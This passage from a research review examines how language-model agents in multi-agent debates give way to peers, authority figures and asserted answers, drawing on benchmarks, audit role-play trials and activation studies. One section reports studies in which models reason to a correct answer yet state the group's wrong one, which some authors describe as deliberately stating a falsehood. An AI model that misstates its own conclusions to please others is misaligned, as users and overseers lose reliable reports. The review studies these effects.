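The shift depended heavily on how plausible the word was. With ten participants, it averaged 49 points for a word the model often wrote unprompted. The shift against the model's favorite word was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that was close in meaning, and 24 points for a less similar one. It was zero for a word with a very different meaning.

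A good reasoner would show some of this pattern, because the same evidence can shift an option's share a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the share starts. Suppose one peer's answer multiplies the odds of an option by seven, as in the four-option example. If the model already chose that option 40% of the time, its share would rise to 82%. A share of 0.1% would rise only to 0.7%.

This does not explain why ten peers had no more effect than one on the most implausible words. Ten independent answers of that quality would multiply the odds by about 280 million and overturn almost any initial view. The models must have either ruled those words out altogether or not treated the ten participants as fully independent. Results for the other words suggest the second explanation, since shifts grew between one and five participants but changed by less than three points between five and ten.

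Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate words a model already uses with informational influence, and words it had never written with something closer to normative influence. This distinction is doubtful, because a near-synonym can be a good answer even if the model never wrote it in 100 attempts. For the same reason, a shift toward a peer's word is often not an error. The experiment shows how far frontier models will follow a group when several answers are acceptable.

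### Confidence and track record

In a debate, agents may also say how sure they are. In the speaker-free study, models lost 55.1% of their correct answers when named people simply stated the wrong answer, and 66.8% when those people used phrases like "I'm fairly sure". The conversational version also had a different introduction and more varied wording, so the 11.7-point difference may not be due to stated confidence alone. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tests an agent that decides on behalf of others, and reports that its accuracy fell when it faced more opponents, more capable opponents or longer arguments.

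A peer's past accuracy is better evidence than its tone, and it is a separate cue from a professional title. In one BenchForm test, six peers answer correctly for several rounds and then all give a wrong answer. The five large models lost an average of 31.3% of their correct answers, compared with 23.5% when the peers had no history. For Llama3-70B, the loss grew from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. The models were not told whether the earlier answers were right, so they had to judge the peers' accuracy for themselves.

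This was not obviously a mistake. If peers have been right five times in a row, a reasonable agent should give their sixth answer more weight. That policy fails in this experiment because the sixth answer is always scripted to be wrong.

BenchForm also reverses the history, so that the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. The average loss here was 47.2%, which Weng and colleagues again call a conformity rate. But a model that abandons its correct answer in the last round is moving away from the answer its peers now give, so conformity to that answer did not cause the error.

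Song and colleagues introduced the KAIROS benchmark in 2025 to study peer reliability and a history of trust more directly. Soffer and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models resist peers better but remain vulnerable on questions near the limit of their ability. Hu and Qu point out that experiments of this kind always have a speaker present. They can compare trusted peers with distrusted ones, but they can't measure how much of the revision would have happened without any peer.

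### An audit estimate under challenge

A model may behave differently when it has a professional role and an estimate to defend. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) had models play a senior associate at an audit firm who must estimate a reserve in a client's accounts. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, while the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2.0 million.

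After the model gave its estimate, it received a message saying that the estimate was too high or too low and asking it to reconsider. The message came from the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer, and included no reasons or documents. A neutral request to confirm the estimate measured how much it would change without disagreement.

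The table gives the percentage of trials in which the estimate changed, first when the challenger called it too high and then when the challenger called it too low. Each figure comes from 36 trials.

| Model | Partner: too high / too low | Fellow associate: too high / too low | Client's finance chief: too high / too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 / 94 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 3 |
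| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 44 | 14 / 33 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75 / 100 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94 / 100 | 56 / 81 | 42 / 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 100 / 100 | 53 / 97 | 0 / 6 |

GPT-6 Astra, which ran at a low reasoning setting, never changed its answer in response to the fellow associate, the outside reviewer or the finance chief. With the partner, it changed its answer in three of 36 trials, always toward the higher, more cautious estimate. Wang could not distinguish these changes from ordinary drift.

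Astra did respond to evidence, and more strongly than any other model. On other first-round trials, the materials included documents supporting the client's explanation, and these lowered Astra's average estimate by 70% of the gap between the audit team's figure and the client's. An agent can therefore resist a bare disagreement and still be easily persuaded by a document, which is roughly what we would want from a participant in a debate.

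The other models differed in whom they followed and in which direction. Sonnet nearly always gave way to the partner and almost never to a fellow associate. GPT-6 Luna mostly moved toward caution, so an average over both directions would understate how readily it accepted challenges that urged caution. The outside reviewer moved the models about as much as the fellow associate did, and Wang argues from this that they distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. Haiku is an exception because it often gave way to the client's finance chief as well.

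Incidental wording also mattered. When the partner gave a view without evidence, adding a sentence about a rescheduled meeting and a booked conference room to the message cut Sonnet's average movement toward that view from 25% of the gap to 10%.

All of the challengers were human roles rather than other language models. The cases had no defined correct estimate, so the results measure how far a model's estimate moved, not how often the model was misled.

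### Right working, wrong answer

A model may adopt a peer's answer without abandoning the reasoning behind its own. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for cases in which a model's written reasoning reached the right answer but its final response gave a wrong one.

One study ran 22,500 trials with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using material from benchmarks for general assistance, software repair and long conversations. The prompts described up to five other AI models as "auditors" who agreed on a wrong answer, but no other model took part. When the prompt described two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on the general tasks, from 100% to 23% on the software tasks and from 98% to 9% on the conversational ones. Gemini's accuracy fell as low as 59%, while Claude showed no such failures with any number of auditors.

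Shehata and Li then compared the reasoning with the answers:

gap = share of trials with valid reasoning − share with a correct final answer

In the highlighted case, the model's reasoning was valid in 68% of trials but its answer was correct in only 23%, so at least 45% of trials combined valid reasoning with a wrong answer. Researchers who recorded only final answers would have concluded that the model could not solve the problem.

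Shehata and Li describe the models as deliberately stating a falsehood to please the group, but their evidence doesn't establish a motive. A model may derive the correct answer, notice that several auditors disagree, and decide that it has probably made a mistake. Its final answer would then be a misjudgment rather than a lie. In some of the wrong answers, the model had disengaged from the task instead of adopting the auditors' answer.

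They also propose a formula in which accuracy declines exponentially with social pressure:

accuracy with auditors = accuracy without auditors × exp(−(task difficulty / resistance) × total pressure)

Total pressure is the sum of each auditor's contribution, which depends on its position in the list, its authority and whether it belongs to the same model family. On the conversational tasks, GPT-5.4 was right 9% of the time with two auditors and 8% with five. If each auditor had added the same pressure, it would have been right well under 1% of the time with five. To fit these results, the last three auditors together can add only about 5% as much pressure as the first two. The formula allows this because each position's weight is fitted to the data, but that also means it predicts little in advance. The order of the auditors also mattered, and in one case swapping two of them raised accuracy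 from 37% to 61%.

Written reasoning is only indirect evidence of what a model computes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) instead examines activations, the internal numbers a model produces while processing text. Answering its questions requires an intermediate fact, or "bridge". In all four models tested, agents that had given in to the majority still represented their original bridge, even when the researchers hid or removed the agents' earlier answers. The study calls this a represented premise rather than a belief, because a model can represent a fact without relying on it.

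*Phantom Consensus* (2026) finds a similar split at the level of the group. Agents first made private judgments, then saw ambiguous public signals about what the others thought. Every model was less accurate afterward. Correct private group judgments turned into wrong public outcomes at a rate of 47.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 43.3% for the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. The agents may have sincerely changed their views, so the difference between private and public answers is not by itself evidence of pretense.

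Asking a model why it switched does not establish the cause. When Weng and colleagues asked two models why they had switched to their peers' answer, Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260. Hu and Qu collected explanations for flips caused by the speaker-free text. Of these, 95% justified the new answer by the content of the question, and another 2.9% appealed to other people or a consensus, although the prompt had mentioned neither.

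### Peers that do not reply

A scripted peer can't be persuaded. In a live debate, an agent with the right answer may persuade a mistaken peer before the next round, which removes the pressure to conform. Scripted trials exclude this possibility, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often a live debate will end in a wrong answer. Most of the scripts also give answers without reasons, so we can't see whether a good argument would have prevailed.

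The scripts are less artificial in another respect. Hu and Qu's scripted peers usually pushed the wrong option that the model itself found most plausible, and a debate among copies of one model could easily produce that same error in several agents at once.

Conformity rates in small models are a poor guide to those in larger models, which may conform more or less. In BenchForm, the Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters kept 19.6% of its correct answers despite its peers' misleading histories, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept 57.6%. Among the Qwen2.5 models in the speaker-free study, susceptibility instead rose with size, from 62.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 91.8% at 7 billion.

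Frontier models also differ widely. GPT-6 Astra ignored its fellow associate in all 72 audit trials. When ten participants chose words that Gemini 3.8 Flash already used, Gemini shifted toward those words by 73 points. The tasks are too different to rank the two models. We also don't know how much of Gemini's shift depended on the participants, because Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test the same words without them.

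## Live debates compared with agents that see no peers

When every agent in a debate is a real model, the researcher no longer chooses what the receiver reads. Some peers will be right, and the quality of their arguments will depend on the model. To measure the effect of their messages, a study needs a control in which agents see no peers, and many studies of live debates don't have one.

Wynn and colleagues had groups of three agents debate for two rounds, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither peer shared it, and they did so more readily in the second round than in the first. Offering a notional payoff for correct answers did not help, and in many cases it increased the number of switches from correct to wrong.

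Agents that ignored their peers completely could still produce much of the pattern that looks like peer pressure, in which agents abandon correct answers more often when no peer agrees. Suppose three agents answer a set of questions, half of them easy, so that each agent is right 90% of the time, and half hard, so that each is right 30% of the time. Every agent then answers again from scratch. Among agents that were right at first, 12% of those whose peers were both right will now be wrong, compared with 67% of those whose peers were both wrong. The second group does worse because most of its members face hard questions, where a correct first answer was partly luck.

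Comparing the number of C→W and W→C flips can also mislead. A group that starts out 80% correct has four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If it changed one answer in ten at random, it would make eight C→W flips per hundred answers and at most two W→C flips.

Accuracy before and after debate is better evidence. After debating, seven of Wynn and colleagues' ten groups did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and four did worse on grade-school math, in addition to the losses on common-sense questions. A group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU but gained 3.8 points on math. However, the baseline is the agents' first answers, so these results don't show how the agents would have done on a second attempt alone.

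### Three second answers from one first answer

Hao and colleagues designed their main experiment to supply that second attempt. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those lacked later records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. In each pair, the agent gave three new answers in separate runs, all starting from the same first answer:

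- with no peers, where the prompt repeated the question and the agent's earlier answer;
- with the answers of the four peers added;
- with the peers' answers and their reasoning added.

All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or a consensus. The researchers then classified each pair in steps.

1. In 1,923 pairs (37.0%), the agent changed its answer in the no-peer run. Hao and colleagues set these aside, whatever the agent did in the other runs, and called the remaining 3,277 pairs stable.
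2. In 960 stable pairs, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers alone. This is strict conformity, and its rate is 960/3,277, or 29.3%.
3. In 487 more, the agent kept its answer in both of those runs but adopted a peer's answer when it also saw the reasoning.
4. In 143 pairs, the agent moved to an answer no peer had given. In the last 1,687, it never changed.

Agents that saw their peers' answers changed their own in 2,436 pairs, or 46.8% of the total. In 1,342 of those pairs, the agent also changed its answer with no peers present, so attributing every change to peers would greatly overstate their influence.

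Some of the 29.3% may still be due to chance, because each stable pair was tested for stability only once. GPT-4o's answers varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three identical first calls disagreed in 22.4% of pairwise comparisons. An agent that happened to keep its answer in the no-peer run, then switched by chance to a peer's answer in the live debate, would count as conforming. Hao and colleagues also point out the opposite error, where the method may miss real influence on an agent that happened to change its answer in the no-peer run.

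The published counts allow a rough check of whether peers caused additional changes. In 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer when it saw its peers' answers but not when it saw none. In 581, it did the reverse. Chance alone would make these two numbers about equal, so the excess of 513 pairs, about 10% of the total, is the clearest sign that peers caused additional changes. Their influence could be larger, because a peer's answer can also keep an agent from changing its own, or alter which answer it switches to.

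The only answer in the no-peer prompt is also the agent's own. Strict conformity therefore includes any effect of simply seeing another answer asserted. The scripted trials separated out this effect with the speaker-free control.

### Corrections, errors and the chance to be corrected

Strict conformity was not mainly a matter of agents being led astray. The flips split almost evenly among the three directions.

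| When the agent changed | C→W | W→C | W→W |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| After seeing peers' answers (strict conformity) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents that changed their answers with no peers present had the best ratio of corrections to errors, about 1.6 to 1. The ratio was 1.2 to 1 under strict conformity. The last row has slightly more errors than corrections, but it covers only agents that had not changed when shown only their peers' answers, so it doesn't show that reading peers' reasoning is harmful in general.

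These totals understate how readily agents accept a correction, because an agent cannot adopt a correct answer that none of its peers gave. Of the 1,811 stable pairs where the agent started out wrong, 891 had no correct peer and only 205 had a correct majority among the peers. Overall, agents lost 20% of their correct answers and corrected 19% of their wrong ones, but the share corrected was 38% among the 920 wrong agents with at least one correct peer.

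That comparison is still unfair, because agents that started out correct usually had more peers who agreed with them. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with equal support. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that agents replaced with a peer's wrong answer and, where a correct peer was available, the percentage of wrong answers that agents corrected.

| Peers sharing the agent's first answer | Lost, answers only | Corrected, answers only | Lost, with reasoning | Corrected, with reasoning |
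|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| One | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| Two | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| Three | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |
| Weighted to the same mix of support | 24.4 | 33.1 | 32.1 | 40.4 |

With equal support, agents were eight to nine percentage points more likely to accept a correction than to adopt an error. The row for three supporters is the easiest to interpret because exactly one peer disagrees. Agents followed that peer 18.9% of the time when it was right and 6.3% when it was wrong, although they saw only its answer and no argument. The number of supporters can't explain this difference. GPT-4o may recognize a correct option it had overlooked once something draws attention to it. Alternatively, agents in mistaken majorities may have been less certain to begin with, in which case some would have corrected themselves if they had tried again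 alone.

In the top row, agents that alone had the right answer abandoned it 95.9% of the time when they read their peers' reasoning. There were only 98 such cases, but these are the answers a debate most needs to preserve. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found a different pattern on logic problems, where agents in the minority kept a correct answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one. Whether a lone correct agent keeps its answer seems to depend on the task and the model.

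The earlier experiment with constructed peer answers, in which accuracy rose with the number of correct peers, is consistent with this. All 250 agents tested were initially wrong and stable, so the whole increase came from agents correcting their answers. The majority of peers was still wrong when one peer was correct, but not when more were. The later increases therefore combine the effect of seeing a correct answer with the effect of how many peers gave it.

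### What the peers added to the vote

On the questions where they disagreed, the agents were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone, 44.5% after seeing peers' answers and 45.9% after also reading their reasoning. More than half of the improvement came from reconsidering alone. Under the martingale result, exchange should not push beliefs toward the truth on average, and a test of this has to subtract the gain from reconsidering alone.

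The peers' contribution disappears when the agents vote. The next table covers all 4,900 questions. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, determine the cost.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
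| Vote after seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

When agents read their peers' reasoning instead of reconsidering alone, 107 wrong majorities became right and 107 right majorities became wrong. The net difference in majority accuracy was therefore zero (95% interval −0.59 to +0.59 points), while the exchange used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without changing the majority answer, for instance when an agent joins a majority that was already correct.

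*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reached a similar result with larger groups and smaller models. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B debated hard math and science questions over three rounds. In one control, the agents revised alone. In another, they saw peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which tested whether extra text alone would make them change their answers. This is a stricter test than random text, because reasoning about another problem may still contain a useful method. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was never more accurate. Conformity was high even when agents saw only two peers. In the worst configuration, the share of problems for which at least one agent had a correct answer was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the group got right.

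Debate sometimes does better than revising alone. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) tested panels of three copies of a model. In a follow-up where every procedure started from the same first answers, revising alone ended with fewer correct answers than peer debate. Which procedure does better may depend largely on how well a model revises its own work, which varies a lot.

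The same study shows that a change in overall accuracy can reveal little about how many majority answers debate changed. One panel of GLM-4.6 agents went from 76.0% to 75.5% after debating because it overturned 6 of 152 correct majorities and fixed 5 of 48 wrong ones.

### Different models, different baselines

Hao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with two other models. The strict-conformity rates for DeepSeek and Qwen in the table are calculated from the published counts.

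| Model | Questions with disagreement, of 4,900 | Changed with no peers | Strict conformity | C→W / W→C / W→W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,048 | 37.0% | 29.3% | 295 / 349 / 316 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | about 22% | 39 / 40 / 57 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | about 39% | 37 / 39 / 93 |

Qwen3-Plus changed nearly three quarters of its answers when asked to reconsider alone, but only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, a drop of about 26 points. Yet among the minority of agents that kept their answers when alone, about 39% adopted a peer's answer when they could see one. Seeing peers' answers may lead some agents to keep their own and others to switch, and reporting only one of these results would hide one of those effects.

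Corrections were at least as common as errors in all eight combinations of models and tests, but the evidence was strong enough to rule out an even split only in the main GPT-4o experiment.

How often agents change their answers without seeing peers also depends on the prompt's wording. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A no-peer control is therefore fair only if it uses the same request as the debate. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased no-peer changes from 39% to 47%, while strict conformity stayed between 27% and 29%. In groups of three to eleven agents, strict conformity ranged from 21% to 33%, with no steady trend by group size.

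All these rates come from questions on which copies of a model already disagreed. In another test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, and showed each model three peers with the same wrong answer and one with the correct answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. On the disagreement questions, stable GPT-4o agents with one supporter abandoned 41.6% of their correct answers, though their other peers did not always share one wrong answer. Much of the gap between GPT-4o's two rates must come from the difference in questions.

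### Bad reasons and good ones

More agents changed their answers when they saw their peers' reasoning than when they saw only the answers, but messages in a live debate differ in too many ways to tell why. Hao and colleagues therefore gave the models a single peer that pushed a fixed wrong answer in 500 selected cases, and varied only what accompanied that answer. The generic text in the table praised the answer at some length without discussing the question, while the specific argument was plausible but false.

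| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The comparison is biased against GPT-4o, which appears far more easily persuaded than the other models. The researchers chose the cases from questions on which peers' reasoning had apparently persuaded GPT-4o to abandon a correct answer. Each prompt also presented the correct option as the model's own earlier answer, which for GPT-4o was true in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had originally chosen the answer that the peer was now arguing for.

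Differences within a column are more informative. A specific false argument persuaded all three models more often than generic text did, by 9 to 25 points. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, and it made little difference to Qwen. The specific arguments were about 100 tokens longer, so length may account for part of their effect. Still, the models seem to respond to what an argument says, so a relevant but false argument could persuade them.

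### Suppressing adoption

Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer. It used information available after the first answers, such as an agent's confidence and how many peers agreed with it. Given one agent that adopted a peer's answer and one that did not, the model rated the adopter as the more likely to do so 80% of the time. If harmful adoption were predictable, a system could step in before it happened, but for those cases the figure was 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

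The researchers then told the 20% of agents most likely to adopt to change their answers only if they could find a concrete reason, not merely because others disagreed. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points, beneficial adoption by 2.1 and W→W adoption by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

The same instruction worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to choose which agents to warn. Among the most at-risk agents that had been correct and stable, harmful adoption fell from 52.7% to 39.1% and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. These agents were already correct, so they could not have gained from changing their answers. Without the key, the warning also reaches agents that are wrong and discourages them from accepting corrections.

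### Opinion questions

Qian compared what agents say about agreement with what they do, and found much less movement. The study took five measurements of each debate:

- the agreement that each agent reported with the message it was answering;
- the agreement that a separate model saw in the text of the reply;
- whether the agent changed its chosen option after a turn;
- how the probabilities behind its answers moved;
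- whether its last option matched its first.

The text of the replies matched the agents' own reports in 82% to 92% of cases, so the large effect of tone on stated agreement was not limited to the labels. Under hostile instructions, 12.0% of replies expressed qualified disagreement in two-agent debates between copies of one model, compared with 43.7% in those between models from different developers. But agents changed their option after only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns in the two-agent debates, which is consistent with how rarely they ended a debate on a new option.

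Stating an answer seemed to make a model stick to it. Before Qwen3.8-27B had said anything, it gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 46%. By its next turn, with that answer in its prompt, the probability was 93%, and later objections from a peer barely changed it. Qian isolated the smaller effect of these objections by replacing the peer's argument with neutral filler of similar length. When both agents were disagreeing, Qwen rated its own earlier statement 6.74 out of 7 on average after filler and 5.81 after the argument. The other model tested this way, Inkling, hardly changed its rating.

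Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose whatever they had just read. The share of recipients that replied with qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

These results are compatible with Hao and colleagues' 29.3%, because that rate excludes every question on which the agents agreed from the start, while Qian kept such questions. The 960 cases of strict conformity in Hao and colleagues' experiment are 3.9% of all 24,500 first answers. That is close to Qian's 4% to 5% per turn, but the similarity is partly coincidence, since Qian's figure includes any changes that would have happened without a peer.

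The tasks also differ, since an agent that reconsiders a physics problem may find a mistake in its working, but a question about confidence in the United Nations has no working to check. Qian's models were also newer, and DeepSeek and Qwen3-Plus show how much stability varies between models. Finally, Hao and colleagues showed each agent only its previous answer and asked it to reconsider, whereas Qian's agents could read their own earlier arguments and gave their current option while writing a reply, without being separately asked to reconsider.

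### Telling agents how they relate to each other

Qian's instructions set the tone of single turns. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead used each agent's instructions to describe lasting relationships between agents, without changing the debate procedure. These descriptions, which could be positive or negative, covered how favorably agents regarded one another, how much they trusted one another's statements, or how they responded to one another's opinions.

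The last of these produced the largest effect they report in detail, in a team of three different open-weight models answering 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. When the models disagreed at first, they ended in unanimous agreement 33.8% of the time with negative relationships and 76.9% with positive ones. Those agreements were correct 66.9% of the time with negative relationships and 58.4% with positive ones. Multiplying these figures shows that positive relationships about doubled unanimous correct answers, from 23% to 45% of the initially disputed questions, and nearly tripled unanimous wrong answers, from 11.2% to 32.0%.

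Positive relationships rarely led the team to overturn a majority. When a two-to-one majority was correct, the team ended up unanimously wrong 2.8% of the time with negative relationships and 1.9% with positive ones. When the majority was wrong, the team ended up unanimously correct 4.4% of the time with negative relationships and 4.8% with positive ones. The additional wrong agreements must have come from holdouts joining a majority that was already wrong, or from three-way splits. In the first case the vote would have been wrong anyway, but unanimity makes the group look more certain than it should.

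The effect isn't general, since in a team of three GPT models, positive relationships produced more agreement than negative ones in only one of six comparisons on factual questions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, voting was less accurate with positive relationships than with no relationship text. Calling every relationship neutral lowered both agreement and accuracy in all 12, so a run with neutral descriptions cannot replace a run with no relationship text as the baseline.

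Every agent had these instructions from its first answer, so the instructions could affect how agents wrote as well as how they read. We therefore can't tell from Shen and colleagues' comparison whether receivers became more deferential or senders more persuasive.

### Which peer

Most of these designs compare a receiver that sees all its peers with one that sees none or sees different instructions. They can show that the peers as a group made a difference, but seldom which peer did. Qian's two-agent debates are an exception because each agent has only one peer.

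In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the source of an adopted answer is sometimes clear. If three peers agree with the receiver and it switches to the fourth peer's answer, the new answer must have come from that peer. About 100 of the 644 flips between correct and wrong answers under strict conformity were like this. When two or three peers gave the answer that the receiver adopted, we can't tell which of them mattered without rerunning the receiver with some of their messages removed.

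## Editing messages and reading model internals

A peer's message contains an answer, usually an argument for it, and often some indication of who wrote it. Removing the whole message measures the combined effect of these parts. To separate the effects, researchers change one part and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

Batra and colleagues made several such edits to messages from live debates. They used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, three open-weight models whose internal calculations anyone can inspect and modify. Three copies of the same model debated for three rounds on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. Agents in the no-peer control had the same number of turns. The researchers also ran 12-round debates on 600 of the questions. For the 700 questions without a reference answer, such as moral dilemmas, they could measure whether an agent changed its answer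 but not whether the new answer was better.

### The adoption margin

Many edits are too small to flip an answer but still change how likely the model is to give it. Batra and colleagues therefore add the opening of a final-answer line to the receiver's prompt and read the probability of each option letter as the next token. If the receiver last answered X and a disagreeing peer answered Y,

adoption margin = log p(Y) − log p(X)

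A positive margin means that the receiver now gives the peer's answer a higher probability than its own. Suppose a receiver that answered A gets a message arguing for B. Without the message, it gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.20, so the margin is log(0.20/0.60), or −1.10. With the message, the probabilities are 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, so the margin is 0.22, a shift of 1.32. If the receiver gets only the peer's answer, without the argument, the probabilities might be 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B. The margin is then −0.79, a shift of 0.31, and A is still more probable than B.

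The margin is measured in logits. With natural logarithms, a shift of one logit toward the peer's answer multiplies the odds of that answer over the receiver's own by about 2.7. The margin compares only these two answers, so it may not show a move to a third option.

### Answers, arguments and conclusions

Batra and colleagues compared the effect of a peer's answer with that of its reasoning by giving receivers four versions of the same first-round prompt: one with the peers' full responses, one with only their final-answer lines, one with their responses minus those lines, and one with no peer responses. On Qwen, the full responses raised the adoption margin by an average of 1.95 logits, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the answers alone by 0.59. With increases of these sizes, a receiver otherwise evenly split between the two answers would choose the peer's over its own about 88%, 79% and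 64% of the time, respectively.

Batra and colleagues divide the reasoning effect by the sum of the two separate effects and conclude that reasoning accounts for 69% of the influence. The share was similar for knowledge, safety and values questions, and was 60% on Gemma. This measure probably overstates the role of reasoning, because a worked solution usually reveals its answer even without the last line.

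The separate effects of a message's answer and its reasoning also don't always sum to the effect of the full message. Their sum nearly equaled the full effect on Qwen, but was 0.43 logits too high on Gemma and 0.69 logits too low on Llama, where the answer and reasoning had more effect together than their separate effects would suggest. There is thus no general rule for dividing a message's influence between its answer and its reasoning.

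Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied two agents working in sequence. The first drafts an answer and passes it to the second, which has its own evidence, such as relevant passages or a description of a database. The second agent then gives the final answer, and the first never sees a reply. The researchers changed the draft's conclusion from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but kept the citations, the step-by-step format and most of the argument.

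In all 11 tested combinations of receiver and task, corrupting a correct conclusion in a message lowered the receiver's accuracy, and correcting a wrong one raised it. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, accuracy fell by 72 points after corruption and rose by 46 after correction, although the 46-point rise comes from only 16 questions. The receiver's own evidence stayed the same throughout, so the message must have caused these changes.

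However, the reversal also changed text outside the conclusion, and the original and edited messages shared only 60% to 73% of their tokens. In a stricter version, Gong and colleagues changed only the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion. This edit had a significant effect in four of nine combinations. A conclusion can therefore influence a receiver even when the argument before it supports a different answer, but less reliably than a conclusion with a matching argument.

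Unedited drafts also misled receivers. Across five sets of tasks, five receivers solved 2,667 cases from their own evidence in at least two of three attempts. After reading the draft, they got 297 of these cases (11.1%) wrong. The highest error rate was 32%, for Kimi-K2.6 writing database queries. Gong and colleagues checked 82 of the errors, and in 77 the receiver had given the same wrong answer as the draft. A second attempt without the draft caused far fewer errors. On the database task, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers when it read the draft and 2 when it had the same number of attempts without it.

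An agent can help correct a peer's answer even when its own draft reaches the wrong conclusion. In one test, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the drafts and was wrong on 87 questions. Its wrong drafts lowered the receiver's accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. When a wrong draft helped, its reasoning usually contained the correct answer.

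Adding a single sentence can also change many of a model's answers. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B arguments for a wrong answer on 400 humanities questions. Without the arguments, the model gave the correct answer to each question a probability above 80%. Three unattributed arguments moved it to the wrong answer on 35.75% of questions. Adding a closing statement that all three perspectives agreed raised the figure to 81.00%, although this agreement was already clear from the arguments. Naming the models that had written the arguments did not raise it further.

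The wording of the closing line also mattered. "3 out of 3 sources" had more effect (82.25%) than "100 out of 100 sources" (64.75%), perhaps because the prompt contained exactly three arguments. A bare statement of the wrong answer, with no arguments, moved the model on 64.00% of questions. In Hu and Qu's speaker-free control, an asserted answer was likewise effective without a named peer.

Kumarappan and Mujoo based these percentages on the model's internal state, not its written answers. They count a question as lost when the state at layer 25 is closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to that for the correct one. Their prompts end with a phrase that forces the model to produce a letter. Without the phrase, almost every condition scored between 43% and 49%. They attribute this narrow range to applying the measure at a position it was not fitted to. When they refitted it for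 one series of tests, the rates again varied widely, from 8% to 68%. The comparisons between messages are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Whose words they appear to be

A debate prompt normally labels one response as the receiver's own and the others as its peers'. Batra and colleagues swapped the receiver's text with a peer's but left the labels in place, so the model read the peer's words as its own. In separate prompts with one peer, they described that peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the margin toward the peer's text, in logits.

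| Change to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer's text labelled as the receiver's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Same text moved to another position | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Strong track record instead of poor | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
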